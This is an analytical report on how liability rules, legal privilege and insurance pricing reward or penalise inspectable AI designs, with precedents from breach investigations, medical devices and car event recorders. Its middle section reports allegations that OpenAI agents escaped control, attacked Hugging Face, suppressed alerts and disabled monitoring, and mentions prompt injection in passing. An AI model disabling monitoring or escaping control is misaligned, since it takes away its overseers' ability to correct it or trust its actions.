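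For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews about this practice with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators between 2020 and 2022. They spoke to lawyers from 70 per cent of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers. They took notes instead of recording, which would have put some people off, and later gave all participants a chance to correct a summary of the findings. They caution that interviews cannot establish exactly how common a practice is or what causes it.

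All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Many lawyers said two 2020 court cases, *In re Capital One* and *In re Rutter's*, had left them unsure whether they could keep such reports from claimants. One lawyer said that about 75 per cent of their cases had produced a written report before *Capital One*, and that at least 75 per cent now did not.

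When investigators did write a report, lawyers usually shaped it. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers also didn't want recommendations put in writing. One gave the example of a client that makes only three of nine recommended improvements. If one of the other six would have prevented a second breach, the written list could hurt the client.

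Some lawyers were more willing to ask for a report if the client's security had been strong, and less willing if it had been very poor or a lawsuit seemed likely. Companies with very poor security could therefore end up with less in writing, even though they had the most to learn. Lawyers also restricted direct contact between investigators and the client's staff, and often refused to share written findings with insurers, which made it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these practices may stop companies from learning from breaches. Their interviews could not show whether companies without a report later had more breaches than those with one.

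An AI developer's lawyers could use the same methods after an accident, and these methods would work better for the trained cart than for the planner. Explaining why the trained cart squeezed past the visitor requires new research, which a lawyer can direct, edit or decide not to order. The planner's settings file is an ordinary business record that existed before the accident because the cart needs it to run, so hiring a lawyer afterwards would not make it privileged.

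### OpenAI's safety records in court

Lawsuits can also force companies to reveal information. Ramakrishnan discusses Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's theory that negligence does this better than strict liability. A claimant who must prove fault has to investigate a company's precautions, its internal debates and the risks it chose to accept. Ramakrishnan also cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it loses in court.

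The chatbot lawsuits fit this theory, though their allegations have not been proven. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI rushed testing and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. A separate lawsuit alleges that Microsoft approved the model's release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they disregarded repeated warnings from internal and outside experts.

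OpenAI is also using its own records in the Raine case, citing a safety scorecard it published to support its claim of thorough testing. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that records like this should reduce a responsible developer's liability. The paper cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough risk-management records could reduce a company's exposure and help it get insurance. But nuclear companies keep many of their safety records because regulators require them, and American law caps their liability for radiation accidents. An AI developer writing a voluntary report has less protection if the results are bad. Lawyers in the breach study were also happiest to have a report when it would make their client look good.

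California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows in more detail how safety records can be used against a company. The state served an investigative subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is relying on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which makes the case different from an ordinary tort case brought by an injured person. The state wants a court order restraining OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

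The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of the state's material comes from OpenAI's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

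OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has worked extensively to understand the problem, including by publishing a technical report and an independent report. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

OpenAI had a figure for its losses of control to give the state only because it had counted them, and the state quoted OpenAI's own research on how hard its models are to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that publishing such research is risky. That would be an example of the effect Ramakrishnan fears, even if OpenAI eventually wins.

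But the state also blames OpenAI for what the company did not know. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it discovered the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state calls this evidence of alarming gaps in monitoring. Not knowing did little to protect OpenAI here because the victim noticed the attack. It might have protected the company more if the agents had caused slow or scattered harm that nobody could trace to OpenAI.

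California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Whoever is right, a company can publish a lot about an incident and still resist handing over its internal records.

### Penalties for not looking

If liability can reward developers for not knowing about risks, a legislature could make that ignorance more expensive. The existing penalties for missing records would not apply to a lawyer who tells data-breach investigators not to write a report. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers who lose a tort case could owe extra damages if they had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company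 had hired no such investigators.

In the table, ignorance costs a negligent maker $40,000 a year when the cause is obvious, and such a penalty would make looking and fixing cheaper than ignorance if it multiplied damages by more than 1.25. When the cause is hard to prove, the multiplier would have to exceed four. The penalty also applies only if the claimant wins, which rarely happens in the cases where ignorance protects the maker best.

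Ramakrishnan also suggests penalising a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a concrete safety precaution that a comparable developer had adopted, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm. This could affect the choice of design more directly. If one frontier developer began using readable objectives, rivals that did not would risk these penalties, provided that courts counted a design as a precaution. The rule would not encourage such a design until at least one developer had adopted it.

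Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which would use tort law to produce the missing information about a harm. This could help people injured later, but the research would begin only after someone brings a case.

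Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would fully solve the problem. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks before an accident, with outsiders checking their work. But Wagner (2004) warns that regulation can also discourage research if companies face additional rules once they assess the harm they may be causing. A law that requires companies to report only the dangers they discover could have this effect. Developers would have less reason to stay ignorant if they all had to run the same tests, whatever dangers they suspected.

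### Keeping accident findings out of damages suits

In American aviation, by contrast, section 1154 of title 49 of the US Code bars people suing for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. Lawyers can use the factual reports of the board's investigators, but not the board's conclusions about the cause. The ban also applies to the board's investigations outside aviation, so in a damages suit over the Tempe crash, a jury could have heard about Uber's one-second braking delay, but not the board's view that weak risk assessment contributed to the death.

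The aviation rule gives companies less reason to fear that investigators will end up helping the people who sue them, and injured people can still use the facts. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack has no such protection. A rule covering only damages suits might not have helped OpenAI against California, since the state wants penalties and changes to the company's practices. The aviation rule also doesn't cover a company's own analysis, which is where the breach lawyers caused the most trouble.

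Schwarcz and colleagues propose a broader arrangement for data breaches. The law would protect breach-response work whether or not a lawyer directed it, so investigators could write candid reports and make recommendations. In return, companies would have to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. A similar bargain could let an AI developer study an accident without its report being used against it in court, though someone would have to decide which evidence the developer must disclose.

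Even this would leave the planner's maker exposed to liability. The multiplier of 4 is a fact about the cart, so the visitor could still use it in court even if the law fully protected the maker's later analysis. Protecting the settings file as well would remove the maker's reason to avoid having one, but it would also take away the visitor's best evidence. Legislators could avoid that trade-off for hospital carts by requiring every maker to keep a readable objective. They could require logs and tests for frontier models, but they would have trouble requiring a readable objective because nobody yet knows how to build one.

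## How insurers price AI risk and what they reward today

An insurer has to price the risk of a developer's design before anyone gets hurt, whereas a court examines the design only afterward. The insurer could charge a lower premium or offer wider cover for an inspectable design, even if the design's only advantage is that its risks are easier to estimate.

### From the application to the premium

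The cart's maker would begin by filling out an application form, on which technology companies typically give details of their revenue, products, customers, contracts, past claims and security. An underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, then chooses a measure of *exposure*, a quantity that claims should rise with. Car insurers often use the number of vehicles or miles, and liability insurers often use revenue.

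Revenue is easy to check but reveals little about design. If the planner's slower deliveries led its maker to sell fewer carts, the premium would fall, but only because of the lost revenue. Trout defends such crude measures because under them developers pay more as they deploy more widely. That may restrain a company that releases products too quickly, but gives it no reason to prefer one design to another.

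The underwriter next estimates expected claims. For the cart's maker, these equal the pure premium of $50,000, or 1 per cent of the $5 million policy limit. The insurer adds its expenses, such as salaries and brokers' commissions. It also has to hold capital for bad years, and its investors want a return on that capital. The premium is therefore a sum:

premium = expected claims + expenses + charge for capital and uncertainty

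Readability could reduce the last item even if expected claims stay the same, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 small robot makers each buy this policy, and all use the same control software. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totalling $50 million. If the software is a planner, the insurer's engineers can run its cost function on thousands of recorded scenes, and they are confident that each maker's yearly risk of a claim is 1 per cent. If the software is a trained network, they think the risk is equally likely to be 0.2 per cent or 1.8 per cent, which also averages 1 per cent.

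To pay every claim in all but about one year in 600, the insurer needs enough money for 20 claims with the planner and 30 with the network. Premiums already cover the ten claims it expects, so it needs capital for another ten ($50 million) with the planner and another 20 ($100 million) with the network. If investors want 10 per cent a year on this capital, the charge is $5,000 per policy for the planner and $10,000 for the network.

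| Per policy, per year | Planner | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expenses | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Capital and uncertainty | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Premium | $85,000 | $90,000 |

Each planner maker saves $5,000 a year, although the insurer expects the same number of accidents from both designs. The saving arises because all the makers share the same software, so if the insurer has underestimated the network's risk, it has made the same mistake 1,000 times. An insurer that covered only one of these makers among many unrelated businesses would need little extra capital, so the saving would be much smaller.

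The insurer with 1,000 policies could afford a thorough inspection, but $5,000 on a single policy would buy only a few days of an engineer's time. Insurers told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of their attention, so a frontier developer is more likely to get a detailed inspection than a small robot maker. Competition makes inspection less attractive, because once one insurer has paid to establish that a design is safe, a rival that didn't pay for the inspection can charge the customer less.

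Insurers tend to charge more for new risks at first, partly because they are so uncertain about them. But Trout also says that insurers in a new market often prefer to sell small amounts of cover without much effort to model the risk, then wait for claims. If several insurers are competing for the business, they may charge too little to win customers and collect data sooner. An insurer that does this isn't charging extra for uncertainty, so a readable design can't lower the premium by reducing that uncertainty.

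### Limits and conditions

Insurers can also limit their losses through the terms of the policy. Many policies cap the payout for each claim as well as the total for the year. In Trout's example, a technology company with a $5 million limit per claim has a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, but the insurer pays no more than $5 million because all the lawsuits arose from the same breach. A fault in one AI model could similarly injure thousands of people, and most of that loss could fall on the developer.

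An insurer that can't price a company's technology may still require precautions. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require defences against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in the material it reads.

A readable objective would let an insurer set more precise conditions. The planner's insurer could require a multiplier of at least 10 and check the settings file once a month. The trained cart's insurer could set a top speed or a minimum test score, but it couldn't specify how the network weighs speed against caution. The planner's maker would benefit if precise conditions made the insurer willing to offer a higher limit, but those conditions would also give the insurer a way to refuse a claim. If the maker cut the multiplier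 to 4, it could lose its cover because of the same settings file that helped the injured visitor win her case.

### What cover costs

Trout gives rough premium rates as shares of the policy limit. *Technology errors and omissions* insurance covers a company whose faulty product or service causes someone else a loss. The last column shows the premium for $100 million of cover at each rate.

| Type of cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Premium for $100 million of cover |
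|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $50,000–$500,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3–3% | $300,000–$3 million |
| Frontier AI catastrophe | 6–10% | $6 million–$10 million |

The first two rates are for policies that companies already buy, though Trout says very large and complex cyber risks occasionally cost about ten times as much to insure. The catastrophe rate comes from conversations with insurers about what they might charge if the law required frontier developers to carry up to a few hundred million dollars of cover. Trout expects that insurers might not offer cover above about $500 million. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would benefit if more developers bought insurance, but it did not fund the research.

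The planner's hypothetical premium of $85,000 is 1.7 per cent of its limit, which is within the range for errors and omissions cover. Expected claims make up 59 per cent of the premium, and Trout says insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent. The catastrophe rate is much harder to break down. At 8 per cent, a developer would pay $16 million a year for $200 million of cover. If expected claims are half of that premium, the insurer thinks it will lose the full $200 million about once every 25 years. If it instead thinks the chance is 1 per cent a year, expected claims are $2 million, and the other $14 million is for expenses, capital and uncertainty.

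A readable objective could be worth far more to the developer in the second case, because most of the premium would reflect what the insurer doesn't know. In the first case, the developer would have to show that its system was safer than the insurer believed.

### Exclusions since January 2026

Few ordinary business policies mention AI, but many may cover losses that involve it. The law firm Jones Day's update *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) lists cyber, errors and omissions, general liability and property policies among those that might pay. Insurers call this unplanned exposure *silent AI*. According to Trout, courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous, which gives insurers a reason to write explicit exclusions.

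Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms published by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional exclusions for harm from generative AI, which ISO has offered since January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from general liability coverage. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for finished products and completed work.

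The second form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The planner's cost function falls outside this definition because an engineer wrote it. The trained cart learned from data, so an insurer could argue that its wheel commands are "responses". The maker would reply that the form's examples are text, images, audio, video and code, and the ambiguity would probably favor the maker.

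If the insurer won that argument, the planner's maker would have cover that the trained cart's maker lacked. But the planner would have this advantage because it wasn't trained, whether or not anyone could read it. The exclusion would still apply to a frontier model that had learned its abilities from data, even if researchers made its objective readable, but not to tangled handwritten code with no clear objective. A planner that used a trained network to spot people might also lose cover, because an insurer could blame an accident on the network.

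Some insurers go further. Independent Agent quotes a Berkley exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", which could easily apply to both carts. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* warns that a builder who uses AI for a single estimate could lose cover if that work contributes to a later claim. Such an exclusion applies regardless of how well the AI system works or how carefully the builder checked it.

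Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt the exclusions. Before they came into force, the co-founder of a specialist insurer told Independent Agent that 95 per cent of insurers would use them immediately. But *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, July 2026) reports that insurers were still weighing their options and that the extent of adoption might remain unclear at least until policies came up for renewal.

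If the trained cart's maker lost its insurance, it would have to pay for accidents itself, so it would still have an incentive to prevent them. But no insurer would inspect the cart or set conditions for how the maker runs it.

### Specialist cover and its limits

Specialist insurers have begun to cover AI risks that other insurers exclude. Testudo, which sells policies backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, designed one for businesses that use generative AI made by someone else. It covers injuries, property damage, defamation, copyright claims and financial losses caused by AI outputs. Independent Agent reports that Testudo did not plan to require "invasive, time-consuming audits" and would not yet insure AI developers. Its customers therefore avoid an inspection that could show whether an AI system has a readable objective, and developers, who choose the designs, can't yet buy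 the policy.

Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a different kind of cover, aiSure, which insures the performance that an AI provider promises to its customers. If the cart's maker insured a guarantee that at least 98 per cent of deliveries would arrive on time, Munich Re would pay when the carts fell below that level. To set a price, Munich Re needs to know how well the carts perform on representative deliveries and how much that performance varies. A network that performs well can get a good price even if nobody can read it. The planner might arrive late more often because it waits for visitors, so the cover can also favour the wrong cart.

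Frontier developers face losses that may be too large for any of these products. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public, that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity. Anthropic also disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses however large they become. The cost of insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits is rising, and its insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

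Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies have at most $20 billion of cover, assembled from several policies. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that might cause $200 billion in harm, and $20 billion would pay for a tenth of that. A premium discount for a readable design could reflect only the part of the loss that the insurer had agreed to pay.

### What AIUC-1 examines

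AIUC has published the most detailed account of what an AI insurer might want to check. Its AIUC-1 standard applies to deployed AI agents. Auditors accredited by AIUC check a company's safeguards and records, while AIUC runs its own technical tests and issues the certificate. In July 2026, AIUC sent the full standard, along with its *Response to Consultation*, to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That version has 51 active requirements, some optional.

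| Area | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limit the data an agent can reach; prevent leaks of personal data and passwords |
| Security | Test resistance to attacks at least every quarter; block actions beyond the agent's authority |
| Safety | List the main risks; test before release; hire outsiders to test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | Reduce made-up answers; restrict and test the agent's use of software tools |
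| Accountability | Plan for failures; name someone to approve each major change; keep activity logs |
| Society | Document guardrails against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

The 51 requirements cover the agent's outputs, what it can access, the safeguards around it and the company's records. None of them calls for a separate, readable objective or for a check that the agent pursues the goal its developer wrote down.

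AIUC illustrates the approach with an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company being audited shows the auditor which payment tools the agent may use, its transaction limits and the records of its past actions. A tester then tries to make the agent break those limits. An agent that pays too many refunds would pass as long as a $50 limit held, whether the cause was training that rewarded happy customers or a misreading of the refund policy. The limit may be all that matters to an insurer worried about the size of a single refund.

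A few requirements come closer to addressing the system's objective. A company must name someone to approve material changes to the agent's high-level instructions and document the approval. This record resembles the planner's file history, and an investigator could use it to find out who told a sales agent to put revenue first. But the instructions may not control what a trained model does, as OpenAI found with the agents that ignored the permitted route into their target.

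One optional requirement is a set of documents about major systems, including "interpretability reports". The detailed guidance mentions the system's characteristics, the origin of its data and the model's behaviour, but includes no test for whether anyone has identified what the model is pursuing. Another requirement limits how much technical detail a company makes public, because attackers could use it, but the company could still show its design to an insurer in confidence.

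AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board not to treat a model's written reasoning as authoritative evidence. It prefers records of inputs, outputs, tool use, permissions and human approvals, since a model's stated reasons may differ from the real ones. It also warns that keeping the reasoning can create privacy and legal problems. Its own standard lists logging the reasoning, where available, as optional.

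Records of the agents' actions would have shown which commands they ran in the attack on Hugging Face, but METR needed the agents' written reasoning to work out why they ran them. AIUC is right that such reasoning needs checking, but without it an insurer would know less about whether the same motive might later cause a different accident.

The standard doesn't set premiums, so it can't be used to estimate how large a discount a certificate would earn. AIUC also acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in wider use of outside assurance, and warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods could create false confidence across many companies at once. Still, a developer seeking the certificate would spend its money on testing, access controls and logs, and could leave its model's architecture unchanged.

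### Automated driving

Car insurers have more data than almost anyone else on AI systems that make physical decisions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road. Since 2024, Tesla has based it largely on an end-to-end trained network, so it resembles the trained cart much more than the planner.

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced it would cut its rate by about half for each mile that Tesla owners drove with the car's driver-assistance system switched on, starting in Arizona. If the normal rate were 6 cents a mile, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year and used the system for half of them would pay $450 instead of $600. Lemonade said data from Tesla's cars let it distinguish automated miles from human-driven ones and account for the software version. It also expected to lower the price further as updates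 made the system safer.

The discount depended on good records, because an insurer can't offer different rates for the person and the system unless it can tell which was driving. It didn't require anyone to be able to read the network's objective. The discount is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a human supervises every mile and people may switch the system on where driving is easy. Lemonade was also the first to offer such a product and may have accepted a low price to win customers and gather data, as Trout describes in other new markets.

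The insurance discount goes to the car's owner, so Tesla benefits only if cheaper insurance helps it sell cars or subscriptions. A lower premium on Tesla's own liability policy would be a more direct incentive.

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver, which makes their record easier to interpret. In December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. The researchers estimated from insurance records that human drivers in the same areas would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo therefore had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims.

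Two injury claims are few enough for luck to matter. But even if Waymo's true average over that distance were seven claims, close to the upper end of what two observed claims would allow, its rate would still be less than a third of the human one. Waymo helped write the study, and its cars drove in only a few cities. The researchers measured claims and did not publish what Waymo pays for insurance, so the study shows that an insurer could justify a large discount, but it doesn't show whether Waymo received one.

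Swiss Re could count Waymo's claims without knowing how the software balances speed against caution. If a readable objective helped Waymo's engineers prevent some accidents, the claims record would already reflect that. Once an insurer has such a record, making the objective readable would earn a further discount only if it helped the insurer predict future claims better.

### When claims data can replace inspection

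The insurer of the 1,000 robot makers would be in a similar position within a year. It initially thought the trained network's risk was either 0.2 or 1.8 per cent. These would produce about two and 18 claims a year respectively, so the first year's claims would give it a good idea which was true. If the risk was 0.2 per cent, expected claims would fall to $10,000 per policy, the network's makers would pay much less than the planner's, and the planner would lose its $5,000 advantage after one year.

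Claims data can replace inspection when accidents are frequent enough for the insurer to estimate their rate and the system changes little in the meantime. An update can make an old record misleading. If a new version of the network ignored people in wheelchairs, the insurer would learn little about it from years of safe deliveries by the old version. Comparing the two versions in recorded scenes would help, and with the planner the insurer could also see which values had changed.

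Catastrophes are too rare for this method. If five frontier developers each had a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing one, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none of them did so in ten years. If each developer's yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 95 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be poor evidence that the risk was 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent, although expected claims would be ten times higher at 1 per cent. The developers would also have replaced their models many times by then.

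Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, and AIUC wants companies to classify them in a common way, recording the source of each failure and the safeguard that limited the damage. Insurers could then learn from many companies' experience. But near misses help to predict a catastrophe only if the two have similar causes. For example, insurers may learn very little from a thousand wrong refunds about the chance that an AI agent will attack a power grid.

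When accidents are this rare, an insurer has to rely on a model of how they could happen. American nuclear insurers, for example, send engineers to inspect power plants and add surcharges based on what they find. An AI insurer could inspect a frontier developer's tests, access controls and logs today. It could also inspect the system's objective, but only if the developer had found a way to make that objective readable.

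## What liability and insurance did to design in other industries

AI developers have not been insured long enough to show whether premiums can change a design. Medical device makers, carmakers and nuclear operators have dealt with lawsuits and insurers for decades, and economists have measured some of the effects.

### Liability and new medical devices

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that product liability encouraged innovation at most manufacturers. The business scholar Michael Porter had argued in 1990 that American product liability was extreme and uncertain enough to hold innovation back. Viscusi and Moore compared large American firms in the 1980s, using spending on liability insurance to measure liability costs. At the average cost, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 per cent, for example from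 4 per cent to 4.6 per cent. At very high costs, the effect was negative. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the growing importance of design defects in liability law.

These figures come from comparing different firms, so something else may explain part of the link. A company that makes dangerous, complicated machines may need both expensive insurance and a lot of research. Research budgets also don't show whether the money went into safer designs or faster ones.

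The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo came closer to establishing cause and effect by studying sudden shocks. One began in 1990, when Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer for the implants and had far more money. Patients with silicone breast implants also sued the companies that had supplied the silicone. In response, suppliers withdrew from the implant market and stopped selling even to makers whose products had nothing to do with the lawsuits.

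Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patent applications for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. The fall was larger for American firms than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. DuPont's own polymer patenting did not fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the benefit of fewer faulty implants.

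The suppliers could have helped test the implants, but it was cheaper to stop selling to the implant makers. A frontier developer could treat the cart's maker the same way. If hospital robots brought in a thousandth of its revenue but half of its expected lawsuits, the developer could forbid customers to use its model in them. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this might happen, particularly if many of the customers are start-ups that a large claim would bankrupt.

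Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. In product categories that attracted mass litigation at some point, a company applied to sell at least one new device in 37 per cent of the years without active lawsuits. That rate fell by about 40 per cent, to roughly 22 per cent, during litigation, and the average case lasted seven years. The rate recovered within about two years after the litigation ended.

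The companies did not patent less during these years, and more of their patents concerned safety. For devices introduced during or after the litigation, injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of all reported problems. This suggests that the devices were safer, but calculating how often a device hurt someone would require knowing how many patients used it. Companies may have delayed new products partly because a redesign can be used as evidence that the old design was defective. The cart's maker would face this problem if it replaced its trained network with a planner before the visitor's case ended.

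The same study offers some of the best evidence that readable records attract lawsuits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, normally publishes reports of device problems. Between 1999 and 2019, it also ran a little-known programme that collected 5.8 million unpublished reports from makers of about 100 types of device. Companies with more public reports were more likely to face litigation, but additional unpublished reports made no difference. This may be partly because the FDA did not allow companies to report deaths through the programme. But claimants' lawyers also search the public database for cases, and they could not search the unpublished reports.

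### Radiation scanners: less radiation, worse pictures

In October 2009 the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The hospital had changed the settings on a CT scanner, a machine that combines many X-rays into cross-sectional images. Over the next two years, the *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation.

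In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) examined how manufacturers responded by comparing patents for reducing radiation risk with patents for other features of the same kinds of equipment. After 2010, each category of risk-reducing technology gained 1.78 more patents a year than the 1.63 otherwise expected, an increase of about 110 per cent. Manufacturers not involved in the accidents also responded.

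Some of the changes added features without altering how the scanner took pictures. Manufacturers made scanners display the dose on the screen and warn the operator if it exceeded a set level, and they added software to record the dose. These features made it easier to check what a scanner had done to a patient.

Manufacturers also changed how scanners compute an image. The standard method turned X-ray readings into a picture in one quick calculation, but needed a high radiation dose to make the picture clear. *Iterative reconstruction* starts with a guess at the picture and repeatedly corrects it, and can reduce the dose by up to 90 per cent. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but shelved it because computing one slice of the body took about 45 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method.

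Faster computers had narrowed the speed gap by 2010, but the alternative was still slower. Its images could look artificially smooth, and by one estimate radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. Manufacturers nevertheless invested heavily in it, and 52 per cent of new CT systems after 2010 offered it as an option. The industry thus accepted a performance penalty in a core part of its product.

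But liability law had not changed, and the FDA concluded that the manufacturers had broken none of its rules. The pressure came mostly from customers who had become more worried about radiation. Doctors ordered about 20 per cent fewer high-radiation scans for older patients, relative to other imaging, while hospitals and clinics became about 25 per cent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Liability may have contributed indirectly, since hospitals can reduce their own legal risk by buying safer machines. A hospital choosing between the two carts might think the same way, but it would be paying for fewer injuries. It would value a readable objective only if it believed that readability helped prevent them.

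### Event data recorders in cars

Cars are the closest precedent for a product that its makers changed so that people could find out what happened in an accident. An *event data recorder* is a small memory, usually built into the airbag's control unit. It continuously replaces old readings with new ones, keeping only the last few seconds, and saves them if the car crashes. An investigator can then find out how fast the car was going and whether the driver was braking.

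In the early 1970s, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended collecting crash data with on-board devices, according to *Automotive Black Box Data Recovery Systems*. But the recorder that eventually became common grew out of airbag engineering. An airbag's computer had to measure a collision to determine whether to inflate the bag, and it stored faults for mechanics. *Recording Automotive Crash Event Data* describes how General Motors' engineers used recordings of milder crashes, in which the airbag did not inflate, to improve the sensors. From the 1999 model year, some of the company's cars also saved vehicle speed, engine speed, throttle position and brake status from before the crash.

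These recordings could show that an investigator's estimate was far off. In one crash, a car ran under the back of a heavy parked truck. The usual software estimated from the damage that the car had lost 23 mph in the impact, but the recorder showed a loss of about 50 mph. Chidester, Hinch and colleagues (1999), who presented this case to the safety board, listed "alleged defects & litigation" among the possible uses of recorders, with unintended acceleration as an example. Carmakers therefore knew early on that the data could matter in court.

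Recorders spread quickly without a federal requirement to install them. Fewer than 10 per cent of vehicles had one in 1994, according to CLM, a magazine for insurance claims staff. *Event Data Recorders* (2006), a rule from NHTSA, the US auto-safety agency, puts the share at 64 per cent for 2005 models. Because carmakers were already fitting recorders, NHTSA had turned down requests to make them compulsory. Instead, it specified 15 items that every recorder must save and required carmakers to ensure that investigators could buy a tool to read the data. The agency estimated that complying would cost up to 17 cents per car, since the cars were already processing most of the data.

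In 2012 NHTSA proposed requiring event data recorders in new cars, but it dropped the proposal in 2019 because almost every new car already had one. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) puts the share at 99.5 per cent for 2021 models.

Courts accepted the recorders' data early on. In *Bachman v. General Motors* (2002), a driver in Illinois claimed that her airbag had gone off for no reason and made her crash. The company used the recorder's data in its defence, and won. In *Matos v. State* (2005), a Florida appeals court let prosecutors use data showing that a driver was travelling at 114 mph before a fatal crash. Insurers use the data to settle claims, by deciding who was at fault and checking what claimants tell them. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, so an insurer usually needs permission or a court order. Insurers have little reason to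 offer a discount for having a recorder, because almost every car has one.

Liability probably explains only a small part of this history. Carmakers had an engineering use for the data and could save it for almost nothing. The prospect of lawsuits may have made recorders more attractive, because the data often reveal what the driver did. During NHTSA's inquiry into unintended acceleration, recorders in Toyotas helped investigators work out what had caused each crash. A recorder can show that a driver never touched the brake, which protects the carmaker. It saves the throttle's position but not the reason the software chose it, so it could not have shown whether Barr's theory about the failed task in the Camry was right. The cart's settings file exposes its maker's decisions much more directly, so the maker has less reason to volunteer it.

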